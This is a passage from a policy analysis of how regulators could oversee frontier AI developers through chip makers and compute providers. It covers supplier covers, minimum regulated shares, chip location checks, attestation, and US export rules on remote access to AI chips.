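| Chip factory | 2 or more | The designer of each chip, and how many it made | Give chips serial numbers, report output, refuse a designer without a licence |
| Equipment maker | 3 or more | The factory that uses each machine | Report new production lines, refuse to sell or service machines |

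A compute provider has by far the best view of what its customers are running, through the billing and technical data it already records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that work were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads a training run across several providers.

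A chip vendor may not know who will use its chips. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that will run them, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, which usually sell to resellers. The path from Nvidia through a distributor and a reseller to a developer has at least three links, but the industry map might show only one.

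American export rules reflect this limited view. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells their chips, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a company can't escape that duty by avoiding the relevant information. A regulator of frontier developers could copy this approach, but it would learn about the sale, not the training that followed.

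Vendors can still pressure developers because developers keep needing new chips. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, as the compute used to train notable models has, the chips it owned a year ago would supply only a quarter of what it uses today. The developer would then have reason to take a vendor's threat to refuse its next order seriously. But refusing an order would take far longer to affect the developer than a compute provider suspending its account, and it could not stop a training run already under way.

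The vendor covers in the previous section included both strong and weak links of this kind. For example, Nvidia counted as covering OpenAI, but when OpenAI trains in Oracle's cloud, Nvidia is two steps away from OpenAI, and Oracle is the company that can see the work.

Regulators can get an accurate count of chips at the factory, but it is a poor place to supervise the people who use them because it has less information about developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a registry that would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, and rates it as needing engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make the relevant chips in 2023, so a registry could start with nearly complete production records. It would still depend on vendors and data centre owners to report where each chip went next.

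### Locating a chip after its sale

Several proposals would let vendors or governments monitor chips after shipment. The most advanced is delay-based location checking. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes one millisecond over fibre, the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the landmark.

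*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than physics allows. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply may also come from a nearby chip. The method needs trustworthy landmarks close to every approved site. An operator with physical control of the chip can also switch it off or block the test, so a regulator would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

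The technology is close to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts software-based checks in the same category as a chip registry, and cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 chips. Alphabet reportedly already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

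Chip companies have given mixed signals about whether they could comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that, according to Congressman Bill Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement the tracking his bill calls for. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had described the same requirements as "potentially infeasible". In December 2025, Nvidia also launched a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

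The larger problem for the targeting rule is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Regulators already know that OpenAI trains models in Abilene, Texas. A location check could confirm that the chips are still there but would not show what they are training. The check would be more useful for finding chips moved to an undeclared site.

Avellar and Grunewald's ratings follow the same pattern. They rate three ways of checking location as highly effective: delay measurements, on-site inspections, and demands that an owner return randomly chosen chips at short notice. They rate no way of checking who the user is or what the user does above medium. The best way of checking what the user does is to audit how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, which again requires the regulator to go through the compute provider.

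Even the highly rated methods can fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with false serial numbers. They recommend combining methods, for example by running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

### Checking what a chip has done

Attestation could in principle show how a chip is being used, which its location doesn't reveal. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can use this area to sign a statement about the work it has done. A developer might then prove that a training run stayed below a limit, or that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model or the data. The H100 has such an area, with secret keys that Nvidia builds in at manufacture.

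Regulators cannot yet rely on attestation for frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which describes the position in April 2026, rates it as still requiring research and development. The paper reports that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once, while frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also broken into similar protected areas on ordinary processors by measuring power use and timing.

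A meter on each chip could report how many operations it had performed. The H100 already has counters that track this, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them through the chip's low-level software. According to an estimate the paper cites, leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, secure meters would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035.

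Some designs go further and would let an authority restrict a chip remotely. The chip would need to renew its digital licence periodically, and in one proposal its performance would fall to 1 per cent if the licence expired. This would give a vendor or government, after a sale, the kind of control that a compute provider has today. These designs need more research, and according to the paper, many countries are likely to object to hardware that a foreign government could disable.

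Within a year or two, a vendor could therefore probably find out where its chips are, but not what they are being used for or how to stop them.

### Bills that would require checks on chips

In December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of checking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in 2025, would require security measures that help show whether someone has diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. A similar export measure had dropped out of the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

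The AI Overwatch Act, one of two other acts in the same package, would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would not reveal how permitted buyers use their chips.

The Chip Security Act became more flexible as it moved through Congress. An August 2025 draft amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a later version in March 2026. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version gives the Commerce Department one year to impose a requirement and a choice of several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that predictable audits would give an operator time to move chips before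 the inspectors arrived. If the final law keeps this choice, it could take effect without requiring any chip to report its location.

The March version of the bill applies only to chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. It would cover new chips for Mistral's data centres in France but not chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene. A regulator that wanted the same information about frontier developers in the United States would need a separate law. Supporters also point to wording that rules out reading the bill as requiring kill switches, so a vendor that found one of its chips in the wrong place would gain no new power to turn it off.

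## What changes when suppliers carry unequal shares

A cover counts a developer as reached if it buys any compute from a regulated supplier. It treats a developer that rents all its compute from that supplier the same as one that rents a tenth. Whether one regulated supplier per developer is enough, as the rule's fourth premise assumes, depends on the supplier's share of the developer's compute and on what the regulator hopes to achieve.

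### Knowing, seeing and stopping

A regulator may want to do one or more of three things: know that a frontier developer exists and who is behind it, see what the developer trains (or at least when and on what scale), and be able to stop it. Even a supplier with a small contract can help with the first, since it normally knows whom it bills. For the other two, the supplier's share matters a great deal.

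*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two ways a government can use a network's hubs against other states. It can watch what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to them (the "chokepoint effect"). Each requires authority over the hubs and suitable domestic institutions, so a government can have one power without the other. Together with its allies, the United States could both watch and block payments that relied on SWIFT, a bank messaging cooperative based near Brussels. It could also watch internet communications, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that companies cut off other countries.

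SWIFT was a powerful instrument because banks could hardly do without it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A developer that gets a tenth of its compute from a regulated supplier is much less exposed, because it can do most of its work where the regulator can neither see nor interrupt it. Farrell and Newman also doubt that their argument extends to commodities that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure. Rented compute partly fits that description, since OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from at least five providers.

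### Shares in the invented network

The next table shows how each developer in the invented network divides its compute among its suppliers. It also shows each developer's regulated share, which is the fraction of its compute that comes from regulated suppliers, under two possible sets of regulated suppliers.

| Developer | Where its compute comes from | Regulated share under {A, C, E} | Regulated share under {A, B, D, E} |
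|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | A 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | A 10%, B 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | A 50%, B 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | B 40%, C 40%, D 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | C 30%, D 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 7 | E 100% | 100% | 100% |

The set {A, C, E} is still a minimum cover, but it leaves developer 3 with a regulated share of only 10 per cent. To rule this out, the regulator can set a minimum share t for every developer. If w(s) is the fraction of a developer's compute that comes from supplier s, and x(s) is 1 for a regulated supplier and 0 for any other, then each developer's constraint is that the sum of w(s) × x(s) over all its suppliers must be at least t. With t at one half, the problem is to minimise a + b + c + d + e subject to:

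- a ≥ 0.5, for developers 1 and 2
- 0.1a + 0.9b ≥ 0.5, for developer 3
- 0.5a + 0.5b ≥ 0.5, for developer 4
- 0.4b + 0.4c + 0.2d ≥ 0.5, for developer 5
- 0.3c + 0.7d ≥ 0.5, for developer 6
- e ≥ 0.5, for developer 7

Since every variable is 0 or 1, the first and last constraints require A and E to be in the set. Developer 3's constraint requires B, because A supplies only a tenth of that developer's compute, and developer 6's constraint requires D. These four suppliers also satisfy the constraints for developers 4 and 5, so {A, B, D, E} is the only minimum set.

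| Minimum share required for every developer | Smallest sets | Number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | {A, C, E} or {A, D, E} | 3 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | {A, B, C, E} or {A, B, D, E} | 4 |
| Over 30%, up to 60% | {A, B, D, E} | 4 |
| Over 60% | All five | 5 |

Supplier B belonged to no minimum cover, but it becomes indispensable once the required share exceeds 10 per cent. Ranking suppliers by number of customers would have put B second, although that method did badly at finding covers. Any required share above 60 per cent, including 90 per cent, needs all five suppliers.

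Unequal shares also weaken the earlier suggestion that the regulator settle the tie between C and D by regulating both. The resulting four-member set, {A, C, D, E}, still leaves developer 3 at 10 per cent. Adding B to either minimum cover also gives four members, but it brings every developer to at least 30 per cent if the cover includes C, or at least 60 per cent if it includes D.

If the requirement is 100 per cent, the regulator must include every supplier with a frontier customer, in this network or any other. Otherwise, that customer would get some of its compute from an unregulated source. Supervising some developers directly instead would not reduce the number of companies to regulate in this network. The links from A to 1, B to 3, C to 5, D to 6 and E to 7 have no company in common, so overseeing one end of every link requires at least five companies.

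Deng and Gu (2020), in *Controllability Analysis of Functional Brain Networks*, used a similar constraint to find small sets of brain regions from which to steer the rest. Each region must either belong to the set or have links to it whose combined strength passes a threshold, which is scaled to the strongest link anywhere in the network. A regulator that cared about absolute amounts of compute could copy this, but small developers might be unable to meet the threshold. Suppose the strongest link is A's supply of 500,000 chips to developer 1, and E supplies developer 7 with 20,000. If the threshold equals the strongest link, as in Deng and Gu's main analysis, developer 7 would need 500,000 chips from regulated suppliers, and no set of suppliers could provide them. A brain region in that position has to join the set itself, and Deng and Gu found that weakly connected regions were more likely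 to belong to it. The regulator's equivalent would be to supervise the small developers directly.

### Reaching developers and cutting them off

In *Identifying sets of key players in a social network* (2006), Borgatti separated two problems. One is to find a few people who can reach as much of a network as possible, perhaps to spread health advice. The other is to find a few people whose removal would break up the network the most, as police might want to do with a criminal gang. The best set for one purpose is often a poor choice for the other.

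Finding a cover is a version of the reaching problem, while stopping developers is closer to breaking the network up. Suppose the regulator can order three suppliers in the invented network to suspend service. Suspending A, C and E leaves developers 1, 2 and 7 with no compute, but developer 3 keeps 90 per cent of its supply. Suspending A, B and E cuts off developers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 completely, which is more than suspending any other three suppliers would. But {A, B, E} is not a cover, because none of the three supplies developer 6.

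A partial suspension still sets a developer back, and we can roughly estimate how far from the growth rate of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer that loses half its compute is back where it was six months earlier. Losing a fraction s sets it back by log(1/(1 − s)) ÷ log 4 years. Under {A, C, E}, the regulator could therefore set developer 3 back by about four weeks and developer 6 by about three months. With authority over B, it could set developer 3 back by 20 months.

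These figures measure only capacity. A suspension would disrupt a developer more if it interrupted a training run, and less if the developer could quickly rent replacement capacity.

### Whether a training run could fit in the unregulated part

A developer that gets half its compute from regulated suppliers may still train a model entirely out of the regulator's view, by training on the unregulated half and using the regulated half to serve customers. The regulator is sure to see part of a training run only if the run is too big for the unregulated compute. If the run needs a fraction r of the developer's compute, the regulated share has to exceed 1 − r.

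In the invented network, regulating the suppliers in {A, B, D, E} covers at least 60 per cent of every developer's compute. No developer could therefore hide a run that needed half its compute, but developer 5 could hide one that needed 30 per cent.

Real training runs may need less than that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year, and a regulator would need to cover more than 75 per cent of the compute to be sure that OpenAI could not do all of them elsewhere. A single run may take a larger part of the fleet for a few weeks, which would make it harder to hide, but a developer willing to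 wait could use fewer chips for longer.

Smaller runs are even harder to catch. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. A million of these could handle dozens of runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If "dozens" means at least 24, each run needs no more than about 42,000. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so one run would take at most 2.4 per cent of its fleet. A regulator that wanted to see every GPT-4-scale run would therefore need almost complete coverage, though a regulator of frontier models would care mainly about much larger runs.

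### Contract sizes and chips in use

Contract values are the most widely published weights for real suppliers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), an investor newsletter article, adds up signed AI compute contracts at face value. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum sums that Anthropic has promised its three main cloud providers. The table combines both sources.

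| Provider | OpenAI, $ billion | Share of OpenAI's total | Anthropic's minimum, $ billion | Share of Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About 300 | 41% | None listed | None listed |
| Microsoft | 250 | 34% | 44.9 | 7% |
| Amazon | 138 | 19% | 110.0 | 16% |
| Google | None listed | None listed | 121.3 | 18% |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | 42.4 | 6% | Not broken down | Not broken down |
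| All signed contracts | 730.4 | 100% | 671.5 | 100% |

Amazon's figure for OpenAI, $138 billion, is the $248 billion it has in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic minus Anthropic's $110 billion. Subtracting the other providers' contracts in the table from OpenAI's total gives the same amount, which suggests that the figures are consistent and that Google has no contract of known value with OpenAI.

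By this measure, no provider supplies half of OpenAI's compute, but any two of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon together do. The five-provider cover calculated earlier includes Amazon and Google. OpenAI signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Of these two providers' contracts, only Amazon's has a known value, so the measurable part of OpenAI's regulated share would be 19 per cent.

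Contract values, however, are a poor guide to where a developer's compute is today. Oracle's contract with OpenAI runs for five years, as Scott (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, and averages $60 billion a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on all its compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, so Oracle must have most of the promised capacity still to deliver. Anthropic owes its three clouds minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean notes that it pays only as they deliver it.

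Prices differ too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and OpenAI $16.3 billion. Anthropic's bill was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but its estimated capacity at the end of the year was 68 per cent of OpenAI's. This may be partly because Amazon's and Google's own chips cost less than Nvidia's. Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity too late in the year to add much to the annual bill.

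The difference matters most for Amazon's share of Anthropic's supply. Amazon accounts for 16 per cent of Anthropic's contract value, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips alone drew about half of the power used by Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. A regulator that required a share of one half might therefore have found Amazon sufficient last year and insufficient once the newer contracts deliver. In an announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The announcement lists up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom.

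A single deal can shift the shares quickly. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That equals a quarter of Anthropic's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison. Over three years this comes to about $45 billion, as much as Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft. The contract has a 90-day notice period, so only about $4 billion is committed at any time.

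### Real covers with a minimum share

Epoch AI also reports that Meta, whose suppliers were previously known only from press reports, has signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents capacity to Google as well as to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's September account. Adding these links, while still counting self-supply, reduces the smallest cover for the eight Western developers from five providers to four: Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral and any one of Meta, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

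This smaller cover is less sensible than the old one. It allows the regulator to leave Google out because SpaceX supplies it. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents. Mistral would still be Microsoft's only regulated supplier.

Requiring a regulated share of at least one half removes both oddities. Google, Meta and xAI get most of their compute from their own corporate groups, and Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral probably do too, so all six groups must be in the set. These six also meet the requirement for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Microsoft and Amazon account for 53 per cent of OpenAI's contract value, and Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025. The minimum is therefore six providers: Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. If the required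 share were 90 per cent, Oracle would also have to be in the set to meet the requirement for OpenAI.

OpenAI's margin is thin because it depends on a rounded figure for Oracle and on contracts that will take years to deliver. The six forced members are more certain, but they are also the groups of six of the eight developers, so the regulator would reach only OpenAI and Anthropic through another company. A rule that counts only suppliers with a meaningful share therefore comes close to regulating developers directly.

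Choosing the largest owners of compute gives a different list, which can leave out a particular developer's suppliers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Regulating those five would miss xAI, because nearly all of its estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents were in SpaceX's own data centres.

### What a provider can see

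Regulating a provider's share of computing is useful only if the provider can tell something about the work being done. Providers can often recognize a large training run from billing and technical data because it tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic among them, while use of a finished model rises and falls with user demand.

How much a supplier can see of a developer's work also depends on what the supplier sells. A company that rents out whole machines may know little beyond their number and power draw. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by contrast, offer Anthropic's finished models to their own cloud customers and run the models themselves. Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If a regulated supplier's whole share went to this use, it would know a lot about how people used the developer's finished models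 but nothing about the training of new ones.

Privacy law mostly limits the content that a provider may inspect. Farrell and Newman point out that European law restricts the data that commercial internet providers may collect or store, which makes it harder for European governments to use those providers for surveillance. User prompts are often personal data, but the number of chip-hours a corporation bought is not, so a scheme that collected only totals would raise fewer legal difficulties than one that searched workloads.

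Commercial secrecy may be the harder limit. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own models, and a competitor could use detailed records of Anthropic's chip use to tell when Anthropic had started a large run. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for totals at fixed intervals and forbidding each company's cloud business to share them with its AI laboratory.

No provider can work out the regulated share alone, because it doesn't know what the customer buys elsewhere. Outside estimates of the customer's total are too rough to use instead. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 842,000 to 1.717 million H100-equivalents. If Amazon reported supplying 600,000 of them, its share could be from 35 to 71 per cent. To check a threshold of one half, the regulator would need the total from Anthropic or reports from all its suppliers.

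Even the developer's total compute depends on what the regulator counts. Microsoft's own products that run OpenAI's models may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI rents, and OpenAI does not control that compute. A regulator that wanted to observe training would leave it out, but one that wanted to be able to withdraw a dangerous model from use would count it, which would raise Microsoft's share.

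### A second supplier as insurance

Under {A, C, E}, every developer in the invented network has exactly one regulated supplier. If A's small contract with developer 3 ended, or if the regulator had listed that contract by mistake, developer 3 would have no regulated supplier. Regulating a second supplier for each developer protects against this. In the integer program, the 1 on the right of each constraint becomes a 2, except for developers with only one supplier.

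In this network, the insurance again requires all five suppliers in the set, because developers 3 and 4 need both A and B, developer 6 needs both C and D, and developer 7 needs E. Developers 1, 2 and 7 remain uninsured because they have only one supplier each.

A developer can have a large regulated share and still depend on one regulated supplier. Under {A, B, D, E}, developer 6 has a regulated share of 70 per cent, all of it from D, so the regulator would see none of developer 6's supply if D failed to report. Developer 5 has a smaller regulated share, 60 per cent, but it is divided between B and D, so the regulator would still see part of developer 5's supply if either one failed to report.

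If two suppliers each had a one in ten chance of missing something important, and the chances were independent, both would miss it one time in a hundred. Often the chances won't be independent. For example, if a developer splits a training run between two suppliers to stay below the reporting threshold at each, the second supplier doesn't help detect the run unless the regulator combines their records.

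Among real developers, those that least need a second regulated supplier can get one most easily. The six-provider set above includes four of Anthropic's suppliers and three of OpenAI's, if Google still serves OpenAI. But xAI and Amazon have no confirmed outside compute provider. For xAI and Mistral, the practical second supplier is Nvidia, which sells them chips. Adding Nvidia would make the set one company larger and also give OpenAI and Anthropic another regulated supplier. Nvidia would see much less than a compute provider, but its sales records are a separate source and could reveal a data centre that the developer's own group had failed to report.

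### When one small link is enough

Defenders of the plain cover could reply that a large regulated share is unnecessary, because the supplier's only job is to identify the developer. Once A has reported developer 3 as a customer, the regulator can go to developer 3 and demand a list of its other suppliers, a safety report or access for inspectors. A's 10 per cent share identifies the developer as well as B's 90 per cent does. The regulator's power over the developer then comes from the law rather than from the supplier's ability to watch or interrupt the work.

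This reply is sound for a regulator that has such powers, but it preserves the fourth premise only by making the aim more modest. The duty must also apply to small accounts. If suppliers had to report only customers that used more than 100 units of their compute a year, and developer 3 used 500 units in total but only 50 from A, A would not have to report it.

The greater difficulty is that the regulator had to know about all seven developers before it could calculate the cover. Supplier reports about those seven would confirm who they are and keep the information current, but they wouldn't reveal a developer missing from the list. If an eighth developer rented everything from B, the cover {A, C, E} would miss it. To find unknown developers, a regulator would have to oversee every supplier that could rent a newcomer enough compute for a frontier training run, even if that supplier has no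 frontier customer today.

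## How existing rules choose which suppliers to bind

In the covers calculated so far, the regulator could choose any supplier. In practice, a government can bind companies in its own territory, but it can bind foreign companies only if they need something from it. The targeting rule's fifth premise, that the regulator has authority over the suppliers it chooses, fails when a developer buys only from suppliers outside that authority. Governments already decide which suppliers to bind in several ways. None of these involves computing a cover, though two schemes from financial regulation come fairly close to choosing a small critical set.

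### When a supplier is out of reach

Suppose supplier E in the invented network is abroad, outside the regulator's authority. The variable e must then be 0, but developer 7's constraint requires e ≥ 1, so no permitted set of suppliers reaches developer 7. Supplier A together with either C or D still reaches the other six developers.

A cover made up only of permitted suppliers exists exactly when every developer buys from at least one of them. If a developer buys from none of them, a solver can leave that developer out and cover the rest. The drop from the original three suppliers to two comes from leaving out a developer, but it is easy to mistake for an improvement. The regulator should publish the names of the developers it can't reach next to the size of the set.

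| Suppliers abroad | Developers out of reach | Smallest permitted sets for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | B, E and either C or D |
| B | None | A, E and either C or D |
| C | None | A, D and E |
| E | 7 | A and either C or D |
| C and D | 6 | A, B and E |

Losing A changes the answer most. B is in no minimum cover of the full network, but without A it is the only supplier that can reach developers 3 and 4. A regulator that classified suppliers before checking its legal powers would have dismissed B as redundant.

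Governments can avoid some of this by working together. Suppose A and D are in one country and B, C and E in another, and each government tries to reach every developer it can. Each then has to regulate all of its own suppliers, so all five have duties. If the two governments shared their reports, three suppliers would be enough.

Mistral may be a real example of this problem for a US regulator, since it runs its own data centres in France and may no longer buy from Google.

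A government can also regulate a foreign supplier by controlling something the supplier needs. In the longer supply chain described earlier, factory Q makes E's chips. If Q is in the regulator's country, the regulator could allow Q to supply E only if E reports on its customers. American export controls work roughly this way.

### The American rule on remote access

In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. But a company from elsewhere could buy the chips, install them in a third country and rent them to a Chinese customer. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of doing this, according to *U.S.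 tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. Officials decide applications case by case.

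"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

OpenAI's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 760 H100s about two years at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed. A customer who stayed below the threshold at a single site could hardly train a frontier model there.

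A customer could still rent a little from each of many sites. To limit this, the rule adds together the computing power that a customer group receives from linked data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 8,000,000 units would together exceed the threshold, though neither would alone. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to customers from the listed countries. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important topics in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

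The licence requirement still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data centre bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later starts serving a Chinese company on a significant scale, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the government published the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

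The rule also restricts chips by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers chips unusually likely to be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the government receives the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence if the reports are filed, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips.

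### What the rule would do in the invented network

Suppose all five suppliers have their data centres outside the United States and developer 5 has its headquarters in China. Developer 5 rents the equivalent of 4,000 H100s: 1,600 from B, 1,600 from C and 800 from D. Supplier D provides its 800 from two sites, 400 at each.

B and C are over the threshold, but D is over it only if its two sites are linked. The rule therefore applies to the chips behind at least 80 per cent of developer 5's compute, or 100 per cent if D's sites are linked. It does not apply to A or E, whose customers have their headquarters elsewhere. By comparison, the minimum cover {A, C, E} includes a supplier for every developer but only 40 per cent of developer 5's compute.

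The November rule thus selects suppliers by their customers. It applies to every large supplier of the customers it restricts, so there is no reason to choose between C and D or to leave out B because another supplier already reaches the same developer. Binding only a small set of suppliers would make little sense for an export control, because a restricted customer could buy more from any supplier left out. The rule doesn't name the suppliers it binds or limit their number. A provider may not know that the rule applies to it until it has traced who owns its customers.

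The bureau expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to do that tracing, including through indirect ownership. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show, do not trigger the licence requirement. A provider that relies on this exception has to know what the customer uses the chips for, as well as who the customer is. ByteDance, for example, runs very large recommender systems and also trains frontier models.

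### Authority over chips instead of services

The bureau used to hold that export controls do not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. It issued an opinion to this effect in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On this view, a customer who used a foreign server received no chip or software, so nothing had been exported.

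The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would give the bureau the missing power, letting it regulate remote access in the same way as exports, issue licences for it and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule instead requires a licence for the chips and treats the rental of computing as a use of them. According to Wiley's alert, this considerably narrows the bureau's old position but does not entirely overturn it.

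The method lets the United States bind foreign companies, such as the Malaysian owner of a data centre, even if they have no office in America, because they have American-designed chips and will want more. Morrison Foerster note that the rule also covers American chips built into a foreign product, however small a part of the product they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and a lower status for their countries in the export control system.

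An overseer of frontier developers could copy this method for a supplier like E, but it would work only while E still needed chips from the overseer's country. The method is also of little use for data centres inside the United States, because an export licence applies only when a chip leaves the country, or when it changes hands or use abroad. Nvidia therefore doesn't need one to sell a chip to a data centre in Texas.

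### Critics and defenders of the November rule

Defenders say the rule completes existing policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed it as an important step that would help protect America's lead in AI. This argument has some force, because it is hard to see why a Chinese company that may not buy 10,000 chips should be free to rent them abroad.

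Some of the criticism is about how the government made the rule. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented for one of the bureau's rules. The bureau will have to interpret technical terms that other agencies drafted, such as "linked data centres", though this does not make the rule a bad one.

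The legal objections are more substantial. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the past "significant but contestable". These claims concern data centres that served Chinese companies before November, at a time when the bureau's published opinions suggested this was allowed. If the bureau tried to penalise such a data centre for this, its owner could cite those opinions. The dispute matters less for future deliveries, where the licence requirement is explicit.

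### American lists of approved data centres

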